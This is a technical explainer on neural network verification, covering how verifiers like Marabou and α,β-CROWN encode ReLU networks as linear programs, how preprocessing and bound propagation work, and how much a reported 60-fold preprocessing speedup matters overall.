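# Preprocessing cost, checkable proofs and reported speedups in neural network verification tools

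## What a neural network verifier decides and how it searches

A neural network verifier is a program that decides whether any input in a given range makes a neural network violate a stated property. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) restates one of its properties: when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness: changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε never changes the class. Testing cannot establish either property because the range contains too many inputs to run, so a verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic over the whole range.

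### Queries and their two answers

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and in most layers applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces all others with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when the sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

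A verification query combines a network $f$, a range of inputs $X$ and a set of outputs $Y$ that describes a violation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether some $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $Y$. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if such an $x$ exists and UNSAT if none does. $Y$ is the negation of the property the user wants, so UNSAT means the property holds. In the ACAS Xu case, $Y$ contains the outputs whose score is above 1500. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

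The two answers differ in how far a user can check them. A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check the output. Even this check is not exact, because computers round numbers and two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, tightened its rules on this in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers reran submitted inputs in one fixed version of a standard network runtime. If the output met the violation condition only to within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but the result did not count as evidence against another tool's UNSAT answer.

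An UNSAT answer comes with no such input to run. It is a statement about every point in the range, and without further evidence, users have to trust a large program that may have bugs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* by making a verifier write a checkable proof with each UNSAT answer.

A very small query, simplified slightly from theirs, will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a row and one output:

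- $x_1$ lies in $[2, 3]$ and $x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$
- $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1)$
- $b_2 = -2 f_1$ and $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_2)$
- $y = f_2$

The question is whether $y$ can lie in $[0.25, 0.5]$. Trying one input is easy. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first neuron outputs 2, the second receives −4 and outputs 0, and $y$ is 0. That input is not a violation, but another input could be.

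### From a network to linear programs

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, usually with a linear function to maximise. Verifiers often need only to check feasibility, meaning whether any assignment of values satisfies all the constraints. Algorithms can check this in polynomial time, so verifiers try to turn as much of the network as possible into a linear program.

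The weighted sums are linear already. The property usually is too, since it consists of limits on inputs and outputs. Only the ReLUs do not fit, because the graph of a ReLU has a bend at zero. The encoding therefore gives each neuron one variable $b_j$ for its input and another $f_j$ for its output, and keeps the ReLU constraints in a separate list:

$$A V = c, \qquad l \le V \le u, \qquad f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_j) \text{ for each neuron } j$$

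Here $V$ is the list of all variables, the matrix $A$ holds the weights, $c$ holds the neurons' constants, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds. In the running example, $V$ has seven entries and all the constants are zero. The equations are $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$, $-2f_1 - b_2 = 0$ and $f_2 - y = 0$. The bounds are $0.25 \le y \le 0.5$, $f_1 \ge 0$, $f_2 \ge 0$ and the two input ranges.

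The simplex algorithm is the classic way to solve the linear part. It keeps an assignment that satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds. At each step, it rewrites the equations so that a different variable appears on the left-hand side, and shifts the assignment towards the bounds. It stops when every bound holds, or when one of the rewritten equations shows that a variable cannot be within its bounds, whatever values the other variables take within theirs.

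A verifier built on this works in a loop, which Isac (2026) describes for newcomers to the tool in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. It first solves the linear program without the ReLU constraints. If the linear program has no solution, the query is UNSAT, since adding constraints cannot create one. If the solver finds an assignment, the verifier checks it against the ReLU constraints. If they all hold, the assignment contains a real violating input and the answer is SAT. Otherwise the verifier picks a neuron and does a case split on it.

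On the running example, the first pass can return $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, $b_1 = 2$, $f_1 = 0$, $b_2 = 0$, $f_2 = 0.25$ and $y = 0.25$. These values satisfy all three equations and all the bounds, but the network would never compute them, because the first neuron outputs 2 on input 2, and the second outputs 0 on input 0. So the verifier splits the query, for example on the first neuron. One half gets the constraints $b_1 \ge 0$ and $f_1 = b_1$ (the active case), and the other gets $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$ (the inactive case). The first neuron's ReLU is now linear in each half, and the false assignment satisfies neither set of constraints. The verifier then repeats the loop on both halves.

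Repeated splits form a tree with the original query at the root. The query is UNSAT only if every leaf is UNSAT, so the search ends at the first SAT leaf.

### Why the tree grows, and what bounds do about it

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP.

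Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, but their proof had a flaw, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original argument for membership in NP was to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but it put no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange guess the phase of each neuron instead. Once every phase is fixed, only a linear program remains, so the difficulty lies in choosing the phases. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These are worst-case results, and real queries are often much easier than $2^n$ suggests.

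A verifier reduces the number of combinations it may have to search mainly by bounding each neuron's input. If the bounds show that a neuron's input is nonnegative throughout the input range, the neuron is always active, so it is just a linear function and needs no split. The same goes for a neuron that is always inactive. Each of these stable neurons halves the largest possible number of combinations.

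Tighter bounds also help with unstable neurons. Verifiers commonly replace an unsplit ReLU with linear limits on its output rather than ignoring it. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a neuron with input between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ has its output bounded above by the line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ and below by a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. At input zero the true output is 0, but the upper line allows anything up to $-lu/(u-l)$. This gap is 2 when the bounds are −4 and 4, and it falls to 0.8 if the lower bound rises to −1. A smaller gap rules out more false assignments, so the verifier can close a branch before splitting it further.

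Tightening bounds during the search cut the number of subproblems by up to 96% in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). But recomputing every bound after each split is slow. The paper reports that for a network with three hidden layers and roughly a thousand unstable neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, against 0.3 seconds for a partial update. Many implementations have therefore computed the bounds of the inner layers once, at the start, and kept them for the whole search. If those initial bounds are loose, the whole search is slower.

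### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a violating input exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query it accepts. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but not complete. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs near them, and can answer UNSAT if none of those outputs is a violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, since a violation may lie between the samples.

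The loop of linear programs and case splits is sound and complete, provided the arithmetic is exact and the splitting strategy is sensible. Bound propagation on its own is sound but not complete. It starts from the input range and computes limits on each neuron from the limits on the previous layer. These limits are always valid but often too wide. In a simple example from Lemesle and colleagues, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2, 2]$, because it treats the two terms as independent. If the final limits exclude the violation, the answer is UNSAT. If they overlap it, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from a real violation or only from limits that are too wide.

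Splitting restores completeness, and the 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much that matters in practice. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entrant, used a quick counterexample search and bound propagation without splitting. It gave 544 UNSAT answers in the main track, while the winner gave 1,982. Splitting accounts for only part of the difference, because the winner also ran on a GPU and used several other techniques.

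Soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but verifiers mostly compute with rounded numbers. PyRAT can account for this by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but this mode works only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed. Bugs can also cause wrong answers, even when the underlying algorithm has been proved sound. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents the verifier NeuralSAT as sound, complete and certain to terminate, yet Ladner and colleagues counted 94 NeuralSAT results in 2026 as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. That count combines wrong answers with SAT answers that lacked evidence, so it does not give the number of false UNSAT answers.

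### Two styles of search and the main tools

Almost all current complete verifiers use some form of branch and bound. They split the query, compute bounds for each part, and drop the parts that the bounds rule out. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes both the older solvers based on linear programming and the newer GPU tools this way. They differ in the work they do at each node of the search tree.

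For each subproblem, a simplex-based verifier solves a linear program, normally on a CPU, which accounts for all the linear constraints together. A GPU verifier runs bound propagation on many subproblems at the same time. Bound propagation is cruder and needs an extra technique to benefit from splits at all. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain propagation treats each neuron separately and may ignore the constraint that a split has just added. β-CROWN avoids this by adding the split constraints to the bound calculation with adjustable multipliers. Some tools also split the input range rather than the neurons, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

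The GPU approach is faster. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for their GPU bounding procedure and 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, which they stopped after ten simplex steps. Accuracy was similar. The advantage of the simplex approach is that it can express a contradiction it finds as a short list of multipliers for the equations, which a separate program can check.

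Four tools come up repeatedly in this field:

- **Marabou** is the main simplex-based verifier, though Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a version that also runs bound propagation at every search state; it came second in the 2023 competition and did not enter in 2025 or 2026.
- **α,β-CROWN** combines bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, and it won in both 2025 and 2026.
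- **NeuralSAT** searches over patterns of active and inactive neurons and, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, explain, learns from each dead end a clause that rules out similar ones; it came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.
- **PyRAT** propagates sets of possible values through the network and splits where they are too imprecise, and it came third in both years.

NeuralSAT probably fell in the ranking because of the other tools that entered. The 2026 report lists the same version of NeuralSAT's code as the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Second place in 2026 went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

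Work on Marabou has continued despite its absence. Elsaleh and colleagues used it in 2026 to reuse dead ends learned in one query in the next. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues built a new proof-producing verifier on top of it.

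## What preprocessing does and what it costs

Before the loop of linear programs and case splits starts, a verifier rewrites the query, simplifies it and tightens its bounds. All of this work is preprocessing. In Marabou 2.0, a component named the Preprocessor does most of it. Wu and colleagues describe its passes in this order:

1. It adds auxiliary variables and linear constraints for each activation constraint that consists of linear pieces.
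2. It propagates bounds over all constraints, again and again.
3. It removes activation constraints that have become linear along the way.
4. It merges variables that are equal and eliminates variables that are constant.

The last step renumbers the variables, so the Preprocessor also keeps a map from old numbers to new ones. It handles all twelve kinds of non-linear constraint that Marabou supports, including max, absolute value and the smooth sigmoid function. The complete search covers only the eight that divide into linear cases.

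### Turning case splits into bound changes

A case split adds constraints to the linear program. In the running example, the active case for the first neuron requires the equation $f_1 = b_1$. A simplex solver can change a variable's bound with little computation, but a new equation forces it to recompute its whole table of equations. The first pass therefore adds all the necessary equations at the start, in a form that lets later splits change only bounds.

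Wu and colleagues give the encoding for a max constraint. For $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the pass creates two new variables, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and adds

$$y - x_1 = a_1, \quad a_1 \ge 0, \qquad y - x_2 = a_2, \quad a_2 \ge 0$$

The auxiliary variables $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how far $y$ lies above $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$, then $y = 5$, $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0$. The added constraints hold for every true maximum, so they remove no solutions. They still allow $y$ to exceed both arguments, so a split forces $y$ to equal one of them by adding $a_1 \le 0$ in one half and $a_2 \le 0$ in the other. Without the auxiliary variables, the first half would need the equation $y = x_1$ and the inequality $x_1 \ge x_2$.

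A ReLU is the maximum of $b$ and 0. The second auxiliary variable would be $f - 0$, which is just $f$, so one new variable per neuron is enough:

$$f_j - b_j - a_j = 0, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \qquad f_j \ge 0$$

The example query in Isac's tutorial has this form. The ReLU constraint holds exactly when $a_j$ or $f_j$ is zero, so the search can split it into two cases with one bound change each. For the active case, it sets the upper bound of $a_j$ to 0, which gives $f_j = b_j$. For the inactive case, it sets the upper bound of $f_j$ to 0, which gives $b_j = -a_j$, so $b_j$ cannot be positive.

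The encoding also makes the linear program slightly tighter. The solver could previously return a false assignment for the running example with $b_1 = 2$ and $f_1 = 0$. The new equation rules this out because it would require $a_1 = -2$, which violates the bound on $a_1$. But this pass alone does not settle the query, because the solver can still return another false assignment: $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $b_1 = f_1 = 1$, $b_2 = -2$ and $f_2 = y = 0.25$, with $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2.25$. This assignment satisfies every equation and bound, although the second neuron should output 0 on input −2.

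The encoding adds one variable and one equation for each ReLU. Isac's example has three ReLU neurons, so the encoding accounts for three of the twelve variables and three of the seven equations in its linear part. On a network with thousands of neurons, the linear program grows by thousands of rows before the search starts.

### Propagating bounds through the small example

Bound propagation takes one constraint and the current bounds of its variables and derives a tighter bound for one of them. For linear constraints the rule is standard. Berthold (2024) gives it in a lecture on presolving, which is the usual word for preprocessing in mathematical optimisation. For a constraint $a^T x \le b$ with $l \le x \le u$, the minimal activity $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest value that the left-hand side can take within the bounds. If the coefficient $a_i$ is positive, then

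$$x_i \le \frac{b - \alpha_{\min} + a_i l_i}{a_i}$$

The numerator is what remains of $b$ when all the other terms take their smallest values. In Berthold's example, $2x_1 + 2x_2 \le 3$ and both variables have lower bound 0, so $x_2$ is at most 1.5. His variables are integers, so he can round this down to 1. A network's neurons take real values, so a verifier has to keep the 1.5. If $\alpha_{\min}$ is larger than $b$, no assignment within the bounds can satisfy the constraint.

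An equation counts as two inequalities, and an activation function has its own simple rules. On the running example, where $x_1$ lies in $[2, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, propagation from the inputs goes as follows:

| Constraint | What follows |
|---|---|
| $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ | $1 \le b_1 \le 4$ |
| $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1)$ | $1 \le f_1 \le 4$, and the neuron is always active |
| $b_2 = -2f_1$ | $-8 \le b_2 \le -2$ |
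| $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_2)$ | $f_2 = 0$, and the neuron is always inactive |
| $y = f_2$ | $y = 0$, but the query requires $y \ge 0.25$ |

The last row is a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT. Marabou reaches this answer without a case split or simplex step, and the query ends before the proof recorder has anything to record.

Propagation also works backwards. The query requires $y \ge 0.25$, so $f_2 \ge 0.25$. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so $b_2 \ge 0.25$. Since $b_2 = -2f_1$, this means $f_1 \le -0.125$, which is impossible because a ReLU output cannot be negative. This derivation does not use the input ranges, and it proves the stronger result that $y$ cannot be positive for any input.

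The pass covers all constraints, so it can start from a bound anywhere in the network. Some Marabou users ask about activation patterns, for example whether a certain set of active neurons always leads to the same prediction. They specify that a neuron is active by setting the lower bound of its input to 0. Wu and colleagues point out that the Preprocessor can propagate such a bound on an inner neuron like any other.

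Looking at constraints one at a time can leave bounds too wide, as interval arithmetic does with $x - x$. In Isac's example, $b_1$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $f_1$ from 0 to 1, and the slide lists 2 as the upper bound for $a_1 = f_1 - b_1$. The true maximum is 1, since $f_1$ is 0 whenever $b_1$ is negative.

Marabou has a separate component, the Network-level Reasoner, that works out the layers from the constraints and bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons. It offers seven methods and uses DeepPoly by default. The Reasoner runs at every new search state and passes the tighter bounds to the search, so only its first run counts as preprocessing.

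### Removing what has become linear, equal or constant

Propagation alone settles the running example, so showing the remaining passes requires a small change to it. The question is now whether $y$ can lie in $[0, 0.5]$. This allows $y = 0$, so the answer is SAT. With the auxiliary variables, the query has nine variables, five equations and two ReLU constraints.

Propagation has found that the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive. Both ReLU constraints are therefore linear over the whole input range, and the Preprocessor removes them from the list of constraints on which the search might split. That leaves $f_1 = b_1$, and the Preprocessor merges the two into one variable. It also eliminates $f_2$, $y$ and $a_1$, which can only be 0. Five variables and three equations remain:

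$$x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0, \qquad -2b_1 - b_2 = 0, \qquad -b_2 - a_2 = 0$$

This is a plain linear program. But its variables have new numbers, and the user asked about the old ones. If the original numbering ran from 0 to 8, the map would be:

| Old number | Variable | After preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 0 |
| 1 | $x_2$ | 1 |
| 2 | $b_1$ | 2 |
| 3 | $f_1$ | 2, merged with $b_1$ |
| 4 | $b_2$ | 3 |
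| 5 | $f_2$ | constant 0 |
| 6 | $y$ | constant 0 |
| 7 | $a_1$ | constant 0 |
| 8 | $a_2$ | 4 |

Suppose the solver returns the values 2, 0, 2, −4 and 4. The map turns them into $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, $b_1 = f_1 = 2$, $b_2 = -4$, $f_2 = y = 0$, $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 4$. The user can run the network on the input (2, 0) and check the output. An UNSAT answer contains no assignment, so it needs no translation.

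Few real queries shrink this far. Usually propagation fixes some of the neurons and leaves the rest to the search.

### Why repeated propagation could be slow

Marabou 1.0 already had the propagation pass, and Wu and colleagues write that it could become a bottleneck there. They do not explain why, but the arithmetic of the pass suggests some reasons.

Preprocessing time depends partly on the size of a single round of propagation. A layer of 1,000 neurons that receives 1,000 values from the previous layer has a million weights, and each round has to use all of them. To bound the variables in an equation with 1,000 terms, a naive program adds up the other 999 terms separately for each one, which takes about a million operations for one equation and a billion for the layer. With Berthold's formula, the program computes the minimal activity once and then, for each variable, subtracts that variable's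 term. This gives the same bounds in a few thousand operations per equation.

Preprocessing time also depends on the number of rounds. A tighter bound on one variable can tighten others, so the pass has to revisit constraints. If a program processes the constraints from the last layer to the first, each round carries new information forward by only one layer. A ten-layer network then needs about ten rounds instead of the one it would need in first-to-last order.

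Propagation can keep tightening bounds forever. For example, if $p$ and $q$ both lie between −1 and 1 and must satisfy $p = 2q$ and $p = -q$, the only solution is $p = q = 0$. In the first round, the first equation limits $q$ to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second then limits $p$ to the same range. In the next round, the same steps limit both to between −0.25 and 0.25. Each round halves the ranges, so in exact arithmetic they never shrink to zero. A simplex solver finds the solution immediately because it solves both equations together. A propagation pass needs a stopping rule, such as stopping when a round improves no bound by more than a small amount.

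Preprocessing runs once per query, so the time it takes adds up in applications that make many similar queries. One of Wu and colleagues' benchmark sets comes from a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions. The method calls Marabou repeatedly on the same network to explain a single image. If every call starts from scratch, Marabou repeats much of the same propagation each time.

### What a 60-fold speedup of one pass is worth

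Wu and colleagues report that a data structure optimization makes the propagation pass in Marabou 2.0 about 60 times faster. They do not name the data structure or give the queries or set-up used for the measurement. Their appendix lists running times for each query, but only for the whole tool, so it is unclear whether 60 is an average, a typical value or the best case. A speedup of that size is plausible, given how much bookkeeping alone can change the amount of work, but it is hard to say on which networks a user should expect it.

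Even if every query saw the full factor, the total time would usually fall by much less. Let $p$ be the share of the total running time that the pass took before the change. The rest of the run, $1 - p$, takes as long as before, so the whole tool becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/60}$$

For a query that used to take 100 seconds, this gives:

| Share of the pass before | Time in the pass | New total | Overall speedup |
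|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 s → 0.08 s | 95.1 s | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50 s → 0.83 s | 50.8 s | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90 s → 1.5 s | 11.5 s | 8.7 |
| 99% | 99 s → 1.65 s | 2.65 s | 38 |

If the pass takes 50% of a query's running time, making it infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. Only a query that spends all its time in the pass gets the full 60-fold speedup. The running example comes close, since propagation settles it without a search. In hard queries with a long search, the initial propagation takes up little of the total time. The change therefore helps most with queries that are large but easy to search, and little with those on which verifiers get stuck.

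The times in the appendix suggest that preprocessing can be a very small share of the total. Some are for queries about whether a robot's navigation network can send it into an endless loop. An early version of Marabou took 0.6 seconds in total for one of these queries and 1,763 seconds for another. Marabou 2.0 answered the slower one in 0.5 seconds. Judging by the labels, both queries concern the same agent at different stages of its training. If they took about equally long to preprocess, which seems likely for networks of the same design, preprocessing made up less than 0.1% of the 1,763-second run, and the speedup must have come almost entirely from the search.

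Time limits can make the same change look more important than the formula suggests. Suppose a tool has one hour per query and propagation takes 59 minutes. That leaves one minute for the search, so the tool will probably time out. Making propagation 60 times faster cuts it to 59 seconds and leaves 59 minutes for the search. A query that needs ten minutes of search is now solved, but the improvement can't be given as a ratio of running times because the old version never finished.

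### Savings that carry over into the search

The auxiliary variables speed up the later search. With them, Marabou 2.0 adds no new equations once it has set up the simplex table. A case split changes a bound, and backtracking (returning to an earlier point in the search tree after a dead end) changes it back, so the table needs only small updates in both cases. Wu and colleagues measured a reduction of over 50% in the simplex engine's running time, but again did not list the queries.

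This saving can easily exceed the saving from propagation, even though propagation speeds up by a much larger factor. For example, a hypothetical 100-second query might spend 10 seconds on propagation, 60 on simplex and 30 on everything else. Making propagation 60 times faster saves 9.8 seconds, while halving the simplex time saves 30. Together they reduce the total to about 60 seconds, a speedup of 1.7.

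Simplex time matters in Marabou partly because the tool's default procedure, DeepSoI, repeatedly calls a linear solver at each search state. DeepSoI adds up how badly an assignment violates the activation constraints, then uses the solver to look for an assignment with a smaller total. Many of these calls share the same equations, so it helps that the simplex table stays in place between calls.

However, the 50% reduction in running time applies only to Marabou's own simplex engine. The project's README, *Marabou*, recommends building the tool with Gurobi for the best running time. Gurobi then solves the linear programs instead of the native engine, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to total running time in such a build.

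Fixed equations also save memory. Marabou 2.0 no longer has to store a copy of the whole simplex table at each split to restore it later. In the appendix's measurements, peak memory for many queries about activation patterns is around 1,000 MB with the early version and about 60 MB with Marabou 2.0. For queries that explain image classifications, it is mostly around 500 MB with both. These measurements compare two complete versions of the tool, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

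The search still has to store some information at every split, mainly the bounds of the variables and whether each neuron is active, inactive or undecided. Marabou 2.0 keeps this information in data structures that each belong to a context with a level. A split raises the level by one and backtracking lowers it, and the structures save and restore their contents automatically as the level changes. Marabou's developers took this idea from CVC4, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints.

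Suppose $a_1$ has an upper bound of 3 when the search splits on the first neuron. The level rises from 0 to 1, and the active half sets the bound to 0. Propagation may then tighten twenty other bounds. If this half is UNSAT, the level returns to 0, and all twenty-one bounds go back to their old values without separate code to restore each one. The inactive half then starts from the same state as the active half.

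Wu and colleagues do not report a separate speedup for this change. They present it mainly as a way to simplify the code and to prepare for two further features, learning from dead ends (as NeuralSAT does) and incremental solving. In incremental solving, a user adds constraints to a query, gets an answer, then replaces those constraints with others. This would suit applications that call the verifier many times on nearly the same query.

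## When more preprocessing saves search time

The 60-fold improvement in Marabou made existing preprocessing cheaper. A verifier can also go the other way and spend more time on preprocessing, so that the search has less to do. The user waits for the sum of the two:

$$T = T_{\text{pre}} + N \cdot t$$

Here $T_{\text{pre}}$ is the preprocessing time, $N$ is the number of subproblems in the search and $t$ is the average time per subproblem. Tighter bounds lower $N$, and a smaller network lowers $t$.

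In this invented example, a fast preprocessing pass takes 1 second and a slow one takes 60 seconds. The search then checks every combination of the remaining unstable neurons, taking 0.01 seconds for each.

| Query | Pass | Unstable neurons left | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | cheap | 18 | 2,621 s | 2,622 s |
| Hard | costly | 12 | 41 s | 101 s |
| Easy | cheap | 8 | 2.6 s | 3.6 s |
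| Easy | costly | 6 | 0.6 s | 60.6 s |

The longer preprocessing pass makes the hard query 26 times faster and the easy one 17 times slower. It takes 59 seconds more than the shorter pass, so even with perfect bounds it saves time only if the search after the shorter pass would take more than 59 seconds. That search time is rarely known in advance.

### Four ways to bound a neuron

A small example shows how the main methods differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let three neurons compute

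$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1)$$

A neuron in the next layer receives $z = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 + 1$. If $z$ can never be negative, this neuron is stable. The third neuron is always active, so $z$ equals $h_1 + h_2 - x_1$.

**Interval propagation** only knows that $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ each lie in $[0, 2]$. It therefore puts $z$ in $[-1, 5]$.

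In **linear bound propagation**, which DeepPoly and CROWN use, the upper lines for the two unstable ReLUs are $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$. Adding them cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$, so $z \le 2$. For the lower bound, the method uses one line per neuron, and the lines $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$ give only $z \ge -x_1 \ge -1$.

**One linear program per bound** uses all the linear limits together. Each ReLU output is at least 0 and at least its input, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 0 and at least $2x_1$. This gives $z \ge |x_1| \ge 0$, so the next neuron is stable. α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, can find the same lower bound of 0 here with a slope of ½.

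**One mixed-integer program per bound** is exact. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $b$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $f$, the usual encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1:

$$f \ge 0, \quad f \ge b, \quad f \le u\,\delta, \quad f \le b - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

If $\delta = 1$, these constraints force $f = b$, and if $\delta = 0$, they force $f = 0$.

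| Method | Bounds on $z$ | Work for one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | $[-1, 5]$ | one pass over its incoming weights |
| Linear bound propagation | $[-1, 2]$ | substitution back through the earlier layers |
| Linear programs | $[0, 2]$ | two linear programs |
| Mixed-integer programs | $[0, 1]$ | two searches, each possibly exponential |

Some verifiers encode the entire query as one mixed-integer program. They still need bounds first, because $l$ and $u$ appear in the encoding and loose values weaken it. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, point out that tight bounds matter especially for controllers over several time steps, where the bounds have to be propagated through every step.

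### Trying cheap bounds first

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave a simple rule for choosing among these methods. For each neuron, their verifier first computes interval bounds. If these show that the neuron is stable, the verifier stops, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding. Otherwise it solves linear programs to tighten the bounds. In the first layer it always stops at interval bounds, which are exact there because the inputs vary independently.

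They tested the rule by removing one feature of the verifier at a time. The task was local robustness for a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. The times are means per image:

| Version | Computing bounds | Main search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s |
| Linear programs without interval bounds first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s |
| Symmetric limits $-M$ and $M$ in the encoding | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s |

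In the last row, $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, so the encoding loses some of the information in the bounds. The total time becomes about 1,300 times longer.

Trying faster methods first more than halves the total time. The search tree stays the same size, at 1.91 nodes on average, because the rule skips only linear programs that could not have helped. The totals include preprocessing, which takes 98% of the time in the full verifier. This preprocessing is worthwhile because only 121 neurons remain unstable on average. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image.

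A verifier can save more time by choosing which unstable neurons' bounds to tighten with a slow solver. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes VeriStable, a tool built on NeuralSAT that does this. At selected points in the search, VeriStable picks up to 64 unstable neurons, preferring those with a bound close to zero. It uses the solver Gurobi to tighten each neuron's bounds, starting with the one nearer zero. In the paper's small example, linear bound propagation puts a neuron's input in $[-0.16, 0.9]$. The solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is stable.

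On 51 hard queries with a limit of 900 seconds each, this tightening raised the number solved from 4 to 6 in a sequential search and from 14 to 38 in a parallel one. It runs inside the search, so the time it takes counts towards the limit. The benchmark left out every query that either of two other leading verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, so the test gives little evidence about easy queries. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists neuron stability among that year's additions to NeuralSAT.

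The same rule works for whole queries. Ladner and colleagues describe several such sequences of methods in the 2026 competition. NNV first samples inputs in search of a violation, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and computes the exact set of outputs last. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its α-CROWN bounds to a mixed-integer program. If each stage takes ten times as long as the one before, the failed earlier stages add only about 11% to the last one's running time.

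Preprocessing counts towards the time limits in this competition. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust its limits to compensate for the time spent loading software, but not for the time spent computing bounds for the real network.

### Costly bounds for a few neurons

In the example above, the linear programs still allowed $z = 2$, although its true maximum is 1, because they limit $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately and no input brings both to their upper lines at once. A multi-neuron bound limits $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute such bounds in Marabou for only two or three neurons at a time.

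Their method starts from the sum of the two upper lines, $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$, and looks for a smaller constant than 2. It tries each combination of phases:

- If both neurons are active, $h_1 + h_2 - x_1 = x_1$, which is at most 1.
- If only the first is active, the expression equals $x_2$, and if only the second is active, $-x_2$. Both are at most 1.
- If both are inactive, it equals $-x_1$, which is also at most 1.

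The loosest of these limits holds in every case, so $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$ and $z \le 1$. The number of possible joint bounds grows quickly with group size. For the form they use, there are 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

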